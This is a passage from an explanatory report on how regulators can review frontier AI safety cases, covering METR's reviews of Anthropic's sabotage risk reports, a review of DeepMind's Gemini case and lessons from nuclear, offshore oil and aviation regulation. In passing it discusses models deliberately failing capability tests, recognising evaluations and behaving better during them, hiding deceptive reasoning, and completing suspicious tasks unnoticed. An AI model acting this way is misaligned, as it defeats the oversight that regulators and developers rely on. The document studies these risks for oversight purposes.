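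The reviewer checks scope first because a failure there can make the other steps pointless. If the developer also sells the chatbot to businesses without the filter, the filter's failure rate does not apply to those customers.

The reviewer should write her own hazard list before she opens the developer's, because reading the developer's list first will make it harder to think of hazards it omits. Barrett's team also recommends working alone first when judging which parts of an argument are weakest. Its members did this before comparing notes, so that they would not all adopt the first opinion they heard. Two of them worked on the defeaters, each taking one branch of the argument and then criticising the other's work.

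Reviewers can find simple mistakes by tracing a claim to its evidence. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic used a staff survey to support its conclusion about AI that automates research. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Reviewers can easily spot such a mistake if they have the individual answers, but finding it from a summary alone is almost impossible.

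Reviewers usually have more objections than anyone can resolve, so they need to rank them. METR calls an objection minor if it is very unlikely to change the main conclusion, significant if it casts real doubt on a claim but doesn't change the conclusion, and critical if it is likely to change the conclusion. If the chatbot's reviewer finds that the filter fails 6% of the time instead of 5%, expected harm rises from 0.001 to 0.0012 events a year. That is still far below the threshold, so the objection is minor. If she finds that 2% of attempts use a method that defeats all three safeguards, expected harm exceeds the threshold and the objection is critical.

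### How confidence adds up

Suppose a safety case depends on five claims, all of which have to be true, and the reviewer is 95% certain of each. If the claims are independent, she can multiply the five figures and be about 77% certain that all of them are true. If she doesn't know whether they are independent, she can still be at least 75% certain, because each claim has a 5% chance of being false and the chance that at least one is false cannot exceed the sum, 25%. She can be at most 95% certain, which happens when the five claims are either all true or all false.

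An attacker has to beat every safeguard, so a weakness the safeguards share makes the attack easier. Shared causes of error have the opposite effect on a safety case. The case fails if any one of its necessary claims is false, so errors that occur together leave fewer separate ways for it to fail.

A reviewer's confidence in an argument falls quickly as the number of necessary claims grows. If an argument depends on twenty independent claims and she is 95% certain of each, she can be only 36% certain of the whole. If the claims may not be independent, her certainty could be as low as zero. To be 95% certain of a five-claim argument, she would need to be about 99% certain of each claim.

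A system can be harmless even if the argument for its safety is wrong, so a reviewer who is 77% certain of the argument need not conclude that there is a 23% chance of disaster. But her doubt about the argument can matter more than the risk calculated within it. Suppose the developer calculates a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, and the reviewer thinks the chance would be one in a thousand if the argument were wrong. The overall chance is then roughly one in 4,000, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the developer has made a mistake.

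Deriving the 95% is harder. One approach, confirmation theory, compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. Suppose a model that lacks a dangerous ability gets a low test score 95% of the time, while a model that has the ability gets one only 5% of the time. A low score is then 19 times as likely from a model without the ability, and a reviewer who started at 50% should become 95% certain that the ability is missing. But she also has to guess what share of capable models would deliberately fail the test. If she guesses one in five, the ratio drops to about 4 and her certainty to 80%.

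Two members of Barrett's team tried this on the DeepMind case. They found the exercise useful for examining the evidence, but they could not use the results directly because the likelihoods were too subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. The team instead reported grades such as "moderate" and "weak" rather than numbers. Barrett and others had a similar difficulty in 2025 when they tried to quantify an inability argument about cyberattacks.

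Testing alone also can't provide the confidence that the most dangerous systems require. Barrett's team notes that engineers of such systems typically have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion. To be 95% confident of that from tests alone, a developer would need to run about three billion tests representative of real use without a failure. No AI developer can do this, so a regulator who wants that level of safety has to ask for other evidence, such as records of how the company designed the system and controls changes to it.

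### Defeaters and residual doubts

Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, lets reviewers judge confidence in a safety case without relying on a single number. A reviewer examines the case from what Barrett and colleagues call the positive, negative and residual-doubt views. In the positive view, she checks whether the conclusion follows from the claims and whether the evidence supports them. In the negative view, she searches for defeaters and checks how the developer has answered each one. She then considers the doubts that remain.

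A developer can answer a defeater with new evidence, a change to the system or a narrower claim. A defeater it cannot answer may stay in the case as a residual doubt, but only if someone has assessed the risk, told the decision-maker about it and accepted it. Bloomfield and Rushby aim for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no remaining credible doubt could change the conclusion. The chatbot's developer could not treat "one method beats all three safeguards" as a residual doubt, because that would reverse the conclusion. It might be able to treat "we tested the filter on only 40 languages" as a residual doubt if it had checked how many people use the other languages.

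The method still relies on judgement, since somebody has to decide which doubts are credible, and reviewers can list only the doubts they think of. But a regulator can argue with a developer about a written doubt more easily than about a percentage.

### The review of DeepMind's safety case

Barrett's team, which included Bloomfield, came from City St George's, University of London, and two AI organisations, Arcadia Impact and SaferAI. Each member worked about one day a week for three months. They worked from the published safety case and related public documents. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on their draft near the end.

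In the safety case, DeepMind argued that a misaligned Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm within the company. To cause such harm, the model would need to understand its own situation and act covertly as well as the most skilled humans, and tests suggested that it lacked these abilities.

At the first step, the reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release or had published it as research. They also had to choose a definition of "severe harm" because DeepMind had not given one. "Internal deployment" could have meant deployment within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services used by billions of people.

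DeepMind had assumed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and concluded that a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers also challenged this reasoning by citing two accidents in which ordinary controls failed, though nobody was hiding anything. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after it installed faulty code.

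The CrowdStrike example is stronger than the Knight Capital one, because the reviewers had defined severe harm as more than $1 billion in losses or more than 100 deaths, and Knight Capital lost less than that. DeepMind could also narrow its assumption to deliberate harm, which neither accident involved. It would then need a separate argument about mistakes, and the reviewers had already complained that they could not tell whether the safety case covered mistakes.

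They then found that the test results gave moderate support to the claim that the model performed poorly on DeepMind's test tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in real use. Finally, they wrote three "counter-cases", which are structured arguments that a safety case does not justify deployment. These challenged DeepMind's reliance on behavioural tests, on human oversight, and on evidence about the model without matching evidence about the organisation.

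The team reports no resulting change to the safety case. It judged the document by the standard for a deployment decision, although DeepMind may have meant the document as research. The team also accepted that the gaps reflect the state of the whole field. The findings are therefore better evidence about what a regulator should demand than about whether Gemini was dangerous.

The review is weaker evidence for Assurance 2.0. One of the reviewers had helped to invent the method, and no second team reviewed the same case without it. The reviewers, especially the more experienced ones, saw many of the main problems on a first reading. The later analysis left out a few early doubts, such as whether DeepMind was really making an inability argument, given how much it relied on oversight. A regulator with little time might do well to start by having several experienced people spend a day reading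 the case, and use the full method only if they find no serious problems.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Reviewers with better access can get a developer to correct its document before publication. Anthropic released its *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) with an internal review and a review by METR. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes about ten weeks of work with the company. METR received the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review and samples of test data, and could question staff in a shared chat channel.

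METR sent Anthropic a list of assumptions that METR's assessment would depend on, and asked the company to confirm or deny each one with a short explanation. Several concerned the model's written reasoning, such as whether training had ever penalised the model for writing about deception. Such a penalty could have taught the model to leave those thoughts out of its reasoning.

Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The original answer seems to have been an honest mistake. A developer can be wrong about its own training even when it answers honestly, and a specific question from outside may prompt it to check.

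METR also asked Anthropic to let employees see the company's answers, and sought interviews with staff who had not seen them, to check whether their accounts matched the company's. By publication it had interviewed only one employee. That volunteer's account was broadly consistent with the company's, but one interview is weak evidence about a whole organisation. METR could not verify the company's estimates of how much computing power it had used for different models.

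An earlier draft of the review contained 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The final version contained 3 significant and 9 minor issues, some of them new. METR still thought Anthropic was too confident that the model had not recognised its tests and behaved better during them, but agreed that the risk was low, partly because the model's abilities were limited.

Some of these disputes came up again over a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. In the *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR again questioned whether the model had recognised its tests, and objected that Anthropic's main evidence for the limits of the model's independent abilities was a small staff survey. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but said it was confident partly because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that a regulator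 deciding before release would not have.

METR's second review (2026) covered the 3 March version of Anthropic's revised report. METR had mostly agreed that Anthropic's training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals, and now agreed fully. It remained uncertain whether the model could hide such goals from Anthropic's tests.

In both reviews, Anthropic settled some of METR's objections privately. METR reports that it received a good explanation but does not always include it, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. In one exchange, Anthropic disclosed problems with an experiment and said that the model had probably done worse than reported at completing suspicious tasks unnoticed. This made METR slightly less worried about that result but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undiscovered errors.

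METR reached its harshest verdict in its May 2026 review of the section on automated research, where Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophe was very low. METR said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported that the model could automate research in a key field.

A regulator has to judge whether the model is dangerous separately from whether the developer has proved that the risk is acceptable. METR's answer to the first question is reassuring. But if the law puts the burden of proof on the developer, the document failed, and the regulator should send it back even if its own experts believe the conclusion. Otherwise developers could submit weak arguments and rely on reviewers to find better ones.

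Anthropic's reports still do not automatically receive outside review. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold it to its public mission, could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 Risk Report but had not, according to thezvi's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

### Testing whether the decision-maker understands

Even a well-reviewed safety case is of little use if the person who acts on it doesn't understand it. Barrett and colleagues observe in their August 2026 paper on understanding that a good safety case used to be evidence that at least the people who wrote it understood the system. They worry that this is changing. Companies are under pressure to decide faster, and AI can now write coherent documents that no human has thought through.

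The proposed remedy is to let others check the decision-maker's understanding. The decision-maker has to understand the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision itself, and why that is the right decision to consider. For example, a regulator might understand why a chatbot is safe enough for a full public release but never ask whether a trial with a thousand users would be better.

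The decision-maker should be able to reason about each of these, explain it, predict how it would change, challenge it and revise it. For example, an official who understands the chatbot case should be able to predict that expected harm will cross the threshold if enough users share a method that defeats all three safeguards. Knowing only that the chatbot has three safeguards is not enough to identify this weakness.

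Barrett and colleagues suggest several ways to check the decision-maker's understanding. She might have to defend the case without help from AI, or find the flaw in a plausible argument that an AI has written. She would also state in writing what she does not understand and whether the decision depends on it. She may rely on an expert for the details of a test, but has to say why she trusts that expert. She should not make the decision yet if it depends on something she neither understands nor has good reason to take on trust.

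The researchers tried the approach on an imaginary robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent, and on the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They report that it led them to change the decision, the system and the safety argument as they went. But they played the roles themselves, and nobody took the tests of understanding they devised. There is no evidence yet that people who pass would make better decisions.

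Another objection is that a busy official could ask an AI to write her personal statement, which would then not show that she understood the document. A live examination would be harder to fake, but ministers and chief executives may refuse to sit one. Somebody can also understand a bad argument thoroughly and still believe it, though testing whether she can challenge it should help. A regulator could require the person who signs an approval to answer questions about it for an hour, in front of the reviewers and without notes. This is the cheapest part of the method and may be the most practical.

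### Time and people

Buhl and colleagues warned in 2024 that developers and regulators would have to build the capacity to review safety cases. One round of the DeepMind review took about four person-months and covered one kind of harm from one model. A regulator would need four people working full time to finish such a round in 20 business days, the minimum recommended for outside evaluators in Europe. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers four categories of risk, so a similar review of one OpenAI model might need sixteen people. These estimates optimistically assume that reviewers can divide the work neatly and that the developer has nothing to add.

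A safety case can also go out of date before reviewers finish checking it. DeepMind expected its argument to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months. The review took three months, although the reviewers worked part-time.

The reviewers spent part of that time reconstructing material the developer should already have had, such as an analysis of how the model could cause harm and a description of the system. They say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for what was missing. A regulator could save a good deal of work by refusing to start a review until the submission contains a defined claim, a hazard log and a description of the system. Developers would object that this lets officials delay a release over paperwork, so the regulator would need to publish these requirements in advance and check each submission against them within a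 few days.

The mix of skills a review needs is another constraint. Barrett's team combined safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and model testing, and some members had never worked on a safety case before. The team suggests that new teams first practise on a small case that another team has already reviewed. People with these skills are also in demand at the companies they would be reviewing.

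### Access that a developer can refuse

A reviewer who depends on a developer's goodwill can lose access when it matters. Anthropic chose not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AI Security Institute for pre-release testing. In a note published by Mondaq, a law firm called this a first for a major model and said it exposed the limits of Britain's voluntary approach. Anthropic broke no law. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has since proposed putting the institute on a statutory footing.

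Compulsory access raises the risk of leaks because more people can reach an unreleased model, and developers may tell a body with legal powers less than they would tell a friendly adviser. But if testing is voluntary, a developer can skip it when it is in a hurry or expects bad news, and those are the releases a regulator would most want to see.

A reviewer's independence can also suffer after a developer grants access. METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report under a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic checked METR's text before publication. METR says Anthropic changed nothing and both sides understood that the check was for confidential information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), which came from a later pilot with several companies, did not need their approval. METR called this a meaningful improvement but said the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Reviewers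 who need a developer to invite them to review its next model also have a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if nobody edits their text.

A few days after the Mythos decision, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. They could learn about problems as they arise rather than from the company's reports, and could talk to many more employees than METR did. In the pilot review, an embedded evaluator with access to the training records might have found the pressure on the model's reasoning without having to ask.

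The main objection to placing evaluators inside a company is that the company still decides what they can see. Evaluators who share an office with its staff for a year may also come to share their assumptions, and confidentiality rules may prevent them from telling the regulator what they find. Martino Lena mentions a Hungarian proposal to place EU safety teams inside the companies. These teams would answer to a public body, which would solve part of the problem, but they could still grow too close to the people they watch. Rotating them every few months would help, but evaluators would then leave just as they had learned how the company works.

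### A list of judgement calls

Martino Lena has a different objection to relying on more evaluators, which is that they would still judge a company against standards it largely sets for itself. She therefore wants the regulator to keep the public list of judgement calls described earlier. She proposes adding the list to the next revision of the European Code and having it follow the Code's existing stages, from identifying risks to monitoring a model after release. Officials could compile a first version from published documents without waiting for the companies' help.

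A reviewer could take her questions from the list when she examines assumptions. She could ask the chatbot's developer why it stopped testing when it did, or why it set the threshold at 0.01 harmful events a year instead of 0.001.

Companies could respond with standard paragraphs drafted by lawyers, as they do with many disclosure rules. They might also dispute what belongs on the list, because the line between a technical choice and a value judgement is often unclear. For example, the number of tests to run depends on both statistics and how much uncertainty the developer will tolerate. The list would not prescribe answers, so a regulator who disliked a developer's choice would need some other legal ground to object.

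Martino Lena says Anthropic's decision about Mythos 5.1 is one of the choices that should be visible. An entry on testing before release would have required Anthropic to explain its decision in writing, though it would not have forced the company to give the institute access.

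## What other industries learned from relying on the company's own analysis

Regulators in several older industries have worked from companies' own hazard analyses for decades. The regulators of American nuclear fuel plants and British offshore oil must also approve the analysis or a summary of it before a company may operate, which no AI law yet requires.

### Nuclear fuel plants in the United States

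Plants that turn enriched uranium into reactor fuel have to prevent criticality accidents, in which too much uranium collects in one place and starts a chain reaction. The radiation can kill workers nearby. In 1996 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, petitioned the NRC to change its rules for such plants. The resulting rule, *Domestic Licensing of Special Nuclear Material* (2000), requires each company to perform an integrated safety analysis. The company looks for possible accident sequences, estimates how likely and how harmful each one is, and names the "items relied on for safety", which are the equipment and staff actions that prevent accidents or limit the harm.

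*Performance requirements* in the Code of Federal Regulations sorts serious accidents into two classes. The table gives the main criteria and their numerical ranges under one accepted method, set out in the NRC's *Use of Appendix A Risk Index Methodology*.

| | High consequence | Intermediate consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation dose to a worker | 1 sievert or more | 0.25 sievert or more |
| Radiation dose to someone outside the controlled area | 0.25 sievert or more | 0.05 sievert or more |
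| Chemical exposure of a worker | Could endanger life | Could cause serious, lasting illness |
| The accident must be | Highly unlikely | Unlikely |
| Approximate meaning | Less than 1 in 100,000 a year | Less than 1 in 10,000 a year |

The NRC treats these figures as orders of magnitude. A company may write its own definitions of "unlikely", "highly unlikely" and "credible", but the Code of Federal Regulations' *Additional Requirements for Certain Licensees Authorized To Possess a Critical Mass* requires it to submit them. An official can therefore look up what the company means by "highly unlikely", which nobody can do for Anthropic's "very low but not negligible".

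A separate rule for criticality requires every process to stay short of a chain reaction, by an approved margin, in both normal and credible abnormal conditions. The company must rely mainly on prevention, so thick shielding around a risky process is not enough.

Many companies score likelihood in powers of ten, so that −2 stands for one in a hundred, and add up the scores along an accident sequence. In one of the NRC's examples, workers sample a uranium solution before they transfer it to a tank whose shape could allow a chain reaction. If they fail to do this properly once in 100 transfers, and the plant makes 100 transfers a year, the failure happens about once a year. The correct score is therefore 0, though an analyst might mistakenly use the failure rate per transfer and score the step −2. The other safeguards then have to supply the entire −5 required for "highly unlikely". The NRC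 warns that evidence can rarely justify −4 or −5 for a single item, so the company would probably need at least two more safeguards whose failures are independent.

The same mistake is easy to make with software that millions of people use. If a chatbot receives a million dangerous requests a year and its filter misses one in 10,000, the filter fails 100 times a year.

### How the NRC checks the analysis

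The company keeps the full analysis at the plant and sends the NRC a summary. The NRC's *Integrated Safety Analysis* explains that officials approve the summary, place it on the public docket and read some of the documents on site. The summary has to identify every item that is the only barrier to a serious accident, so inspectors know where one failure would matter most. During the rulemaking, two commenters objected to describing every process, however low its risk. The NRC kept the requirement because its staff could not otherwise judge whether a company's search for hazards was complete.

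The Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety program and integrated safety analysis* also requires the analysis team to include someone with experience of each process, specialists in criticality, radiation, fire and chemical safety, and someone who knows the method of analysis. Whenever an item relied on for safety fails, the company must record the cause, how long the failure lasted and which other items it affected, and keep the record ready for inspectors. The NRC can then compare the failure rates in the analysis with what happened at the plant.

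Companies may make many changes without asking the NRC. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility changes and change process* requires prior approval if a change creates a new type of serious accident sequence or uses technology the company has no experience with. A company also needs approval to remove a necessary safeguard without an equivalent replacement, or to alter one that is the sole barrier. It reports other changes in its safety records to the NRC once a year. Some commenters complained that they would have to evaluate new shrubbery and paint. The NRC replied that such evaluations would be trivial, but that a small change, such as a new drinking fountain in a radiation control area, could matter.

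In May 2016, workers at Westinghouse's fuel plant in Columbia, South Carolina, opened a scrubber, a device that cleans exhaust air, for its annual inspection. They found lumps of material containing about 100 kg of uranium, against a limit of 29 kg, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Westinghouse fuel facility receives order from US NRC*. No chain reaction had occurred. Lochbaum (2017), in *Kudos to NRC for Lessons-Learned Review at Columbia Fuel Fabrication Facility*, explains that Westinghouse had assumed that only tiny amounts could collect there and had never checked. In an update filed with the NRC that July, Westinghouse acknowledged that the plant's safeguards against a build-up, including regular inspection and cleaning, had been degraded and had failed to keep the uranium below the limit over years of operation.

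The NRC then examined its own part in the failure. Its reviewers and inspectors had focused most on the processes with the highest perceived risk, so an incorrect "low risk" label also made the error less likely to be found. The NRC's *Report on Lessons Learned from Uranium Accumulation in Scrubber/Ventilation System* (2017) recommends clearer guidance on checking the technical justification for such labels. It also recommends that inspectors visit every system with potentially serious consequences within a set period, whatever its perceived risk, and carry out "vertical slice" inspections, which examine one part of the analysis in depth. Besides the Columbia case, NRC staff later listed unexpected build-ups in filters, a junction box and catch trays, and attributed them to improper analysis of credible plant conditions.

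### Offshore oil after Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, a night crew on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded. The walls around the equipment could resist fire but not a blast, and the explosion disabled the control room. Neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil into the connected pipelines. The disaster killed 167 people. A government inspector had visited the platform the month before. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, found such inspections too superficial to be much use as a test of safety.

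Cullen recommended in 1990 that every operator submit a safety case, and this became law in 1992. The operator has to identify the hazards that could cause a major accident, show that it has reduced the risks to as low as reasonably practicable, and show that its management system can keep them that low. An installation may not operate until the regulator has accepted its safety case.

The operator of a new production platform notifies the regulator while the design can still change, so that officials can raise objections before construction starts. It then submits the full safety case at least six months before operation. The operator needs a new acceptance for any material change, and must thoroughly review the whole document at least every five years. An independent body verifies safety-critical equipment. The operator also commits an offence if it fails to follow the procedures in its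 safety case, much as California holds AI developers to their own promises. But an oil company can't avoid an offence by writing a vague safety case, because the regulator would refuse to accept it.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that escaped fuel had most probably reached a very hot air duct. He thought the aircraft's safety case, completed the year before the crash, had been the best opportunity to prevent the accident.

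BAE Systems wrote most of the safety case for the Ministry of Defence. When the company presented its work as complete in 2004, it had left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and more than 30% "unclassified", and did not tell the ministry the scale of the problem. QinetiQ, the ministry's independent adviser, supported the work without having read BAE's reports. The ministry's project team was left to deal with the outstanding hazards.

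One of these was the fire risk from the hot duct. The team rated it "tolerable", so the safety case did not prevent the accident even though it included the fatal hazard. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. People who believed this treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm it. The aircraft had also changed over those years. The duct was part of the early design. An air-conditioning unit added around 1979 brought more hot air through the area in flight, and air-to-air refuelling equipment added later made a fuel overflow more likely.

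Safety engineers call such a document "paper safety". Feakins and colleagues use the term for safety cases that only rubber-stamp a conclusion, and fear that AI developers could produce them too. Haddon-Cave wanted to replace safety cases with shorter "risk cases" that would focus attention on what could go wrong. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea, and they therefore object to Clymer's proposal that reviewers of frontier AI read a risk case alongside the safety case.

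A regulator with almost no knowledge of aircraft could have detected much of the trouble by asking how many hazards were still open, who had closed the others and on what evidence, and whether the independent adviser had read the reports.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX was approved under a different kind of regime, in which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft against detailed standards and lets authorised employees of the manufacturer do much of the checking. Two 737 MAXs crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused an automatic function called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

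Boeing's hazard assessment rated unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two grades below "catastrophic". A function whose failure would be catastrophic must meet much stricter requirements and may not depend on a single component. The lower rating helped Boeing justify relying on one sensor.

The rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and counteract it within about four seconds. According to a 2020 report by a committee of the US House of Representatives, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and found the result catastrophic. The National Transportation Safety Board had pointed out in 2019 that Boeing tested pilots' response to the unwanted nose-down movement from MCAS without simulating the sensor fault behind it. A real fault also shook the pilots' controls and set off false warnings about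 speed and altitude, so crews had to deal with all of these at once.

Boeing also changed MCAS during development. It first designed the system for high speeds and let it move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 the company extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The FAA's flight test staff knew about this, but the Department of Transportation's inspector general found in 2020 that key certification engineers didn't, and neither did the officials who decided how much training pilots needed. Boeing later admitted in a settlement with prosecutors that two of its pilots had misled the training officials, although a jury acquitted the one who stood trial.

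The original assessment may have been reasonable for the weaker function it described. A strict duty to report changes would have helped, but companies usually decide for themselves which changes are important enough to report. An American fuel plant also makes that decision, but it must keep a written explanation that inspectors can read.

When frontier AI developers count on staff to stop a misbehaving model, they also make assumptions about how quickly those staff will react. A test in which an engineer expects one alert shows little about how she will respond to the same alert among forty others at three in the morning.

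### Whether arguing for safety biases the analysis

Nancy Leveson, in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), argues that such failures result partly from the task engineers are given. An engineer who has to show that a system is safe will collect successful tests and tend to read ambiguous ones in its favour, while one who is asked how the same system could kill somebody will look in different places. Leveson therefore advises engineers, as well as reviewers, to look for ways a system could be unsafe, and cites Nimrod as an example of what can happen when engineers try to prove safety instead.

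Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has a similar concern about frontier AI. He expects that writing a safety case would harm researchers' thinking, because they would be arguing that a model is safe. He also doubts that companies would stop if they could not make the case. He would prefer them to analyse and report the risk, since the report would still be useful if the company went ahead anyway. Clymer disagrees about the effect on researchers, and says that working on safety cases has improved his understanding of AI risks.

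Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt is criticising a poor version of the method. A safety case developed alongside the system, as they recommend, would collect much of the evidence about risk that he wants. Better regimes also require authors to look for evidence against their own claims. British military standards require this of contractors, and Assurance 2.0 does something similar with defeaters. The failure records at American fuel plants serve the same purpose, even though the plants don't have to write a British-style safety case.

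But requiring developers to search for counter-evidence doesn't give them a reason to search hard. A company can fill in the counter-evidence section as a formality, as BAE did with its list of hazards. A regulator could ask how often the search changed a decision, for example by delaying a release or adding a safeguard. If a developer has looked for counter-evidence to twenty safety arguments and never changed a decision, either its models are very safe or it isn't searching properly.

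Another reply is that the alternatives also depend on the company's data. Boeing had to meet detailed standards for the 737 MAX rather than defend an overall safety case, and it still made a convenient assumption about pilots. The risk reports Greenblatt proposes would come from the same companies, and METR has found fault with the evidence in Anthropic's. Bias of this kind seems to come at least as much from the author's interests as from the form of the document. Leveson's advice still holds, since a regulator can ask for a search for failures under any of these regimes.

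Nobody appears to have run an experiment in which two groups of engineers examine the same system, one to show that it is safe and the other to find out how it could fail, and researchers count the hazards each group identifies.

### The evidence on outcomes

Leveson also complained that most papers on safety cases explained how to write them and hardly any measured whether they worked. The evidence has not improved much since, and what Buhl and colleagues cite in support of safety cases is still mostly practitioners' opinions. Practitioners know the method well, but many of them make a living from it, and few have worked on comparable systems both with and without it.

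Comparisons between countries are at most weak evidence that safety cases save lives. The US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill reported in 2011 that the offshore death rate per hour worked from 2004 to 2009 was more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones. Many of the same companies operated in both, and the United States did not require safety cases. But the European figures include Norway, which sets goals for operators but does not have regulators accept safety cases as Britain does. Weather, the type of work and the way countries count deaths may also differ. Most deaths at work come from falls, vehicles and machinery, while safety cases are meant to prevent rare disasters like Piper Alpha.

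Those disasters are too rare to support a good study. Suppose an industry has one major accident every ten years on average, and a new regime halves that rate. Over the next 20 years, the industry should expect one accident instead of two. But even if the regime had no effect, there would be a 41% chance of one accident or none, so a government could wait 20 years and still not know whether the regime had worked.

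Leveson has pointed to the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme as a different model. The navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. It then introduced strict certification and audits for the parts that keep water out and allow a submarine to surface. It has since lost one, in 1968, which was not certified. This record is better than any documented for a safety case regime, but it only compares losses before and after the programme began, and submarines improved in many other ways over that period. SUBSAFE also relies on documents from contractors, but the navy accepts only evidence that its auditors can verify, and it applies the programme to a narrow set of dangers that engineers understand well.

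A government considering safety cases for AI therefore has good evidence of how they fail and only weak evidence of how much they help.

### Automated driving

Regulators of automated vehicles already receive safety arguments about systems that depend on machine learning. Since 2021, a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping has required manufacturers to document their safety concept and have their safety management audited. In December 2021, Germany's vehicle authority granted the first approval under the regulation to Mercedes-Benz, for a system that could drive in motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h.

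Governments are negotiating a broader UN regulation for automated driving systems in general, in a forum hosted by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Under the draft, a manufacturer would have to submit a safety case showing that its system poses no unreasonable risk, measured against a competent and careful human driver. The authority would audit the manufacturer's safety management system, assess the safety case, and test the vehicle on a track and on public roads. After approval, the manufacturer would have to monitor its vehicles and report safety problems.

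The audit of the safety management system mainly examines how the manufacturer looks for hazards, controls changes to its software, learns from incidents and decides who may approve a release. Auditors can do this before the final software exists, and their findings remain relevant after the next update. A good management system does not prove that a given vehicle is safe, so the authority must also examine the safety case. But an auditor who finds that nobody follows up on near misses has reason to distrust every safety case the company submits.

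A UN working party approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it to the full forum for a vote in June. Governments have six months after formal notice of adoption to object to a new UN regulation, so this one could not have taken effect by early December 2026, and no manufacturer could yet hold an approval under it. A parallel text is meant for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

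A safeguard in an AI system can become a hazard, as an accident in San Francisco showed in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. It then misclassified the collision and pulled over to the side of the road, as it was designed to do after a minor crash, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented the accident. Cruise later admitted that its report to federal regulators had left out the dragging.

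Automated driving is still an easier subject for a safety case than a general-purpose model. A manufacturer can restrict its cars to certain roads, speeds and weather. Officials can compare the cars with human drivers, whose crash rates are known, and a large fleet soon produces its own crash data. No such benchmark exists for a model that writes software, answers medical questions and runs other programs.

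### What transfers to frontier AI

Staged acceptance seems the easiest feature to adopt. British officials comment on an oil platform while the operator can still change the design, and an AI regulator could review a developer's plans before a large training run, before internal use and before release. OpenAI already holds a safety review before each new stage, so the regulator could attend those reviews. An objection is also easier to act on before training than a week before launch.

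Inspection would also work well for AI. Under the American system for nuclear fuel plants, the company keeps the bulky and sensitive material and the regulator chooses what to read. An AI regulator could leave model weights, attack methods and test transcripts at the developer's office and send inspectors there, which would reduce the risk of leaks. Given the Columbia accident, those inspectors should also examine some of the hazards the developer has labelled low risk.

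The fuel plants' rules on changes also have fairly natural counterparts in AI:

| Change that needs approval at a fuel plant | Possible counterpart for a frontier model |
|---|---|
| Creates a new type of serious accident sequence | Letting the model operate customers' computer systems for the first time |
| Uses technology new to the company | Training the model with a method the developer has never used at scale |
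| Removes a necessary safeguard without an equivalent replacement | Offering the model to some customers without its filter |
| Alters a safeguard that is the sole barrier | Replacing the only monitor that checks an agent's actions |

A developer would object that it makes changes like these every week and can't wait for an official each time. The fuel-plant rules offer a compromise. A company may make any change outside the listed categories without prior approval if it records its reasons and reports the change later. Yearly reports would be much too slow for AI, but monthly ones might be manageable. The regulator would also need to check a sample of the changes the developer decided not to submit for approval, because a case like MCAS would be among them.

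Failure-rate data transfers much less well to AI. Engineers can count how often a valve sticks because thousands of similar valves have worked for years in similar conditions, with nobody trying to make them fail. People attack AI filters and share what works, so a filter's failure rate can jump overnight even if the filter has not changed. The NRC is sceptical of claims that even well-understood equipment has a failure probability of one in 10,000. A developer's claim of the same figure for a six-month-old safeguard deserves at least as much scepticism.

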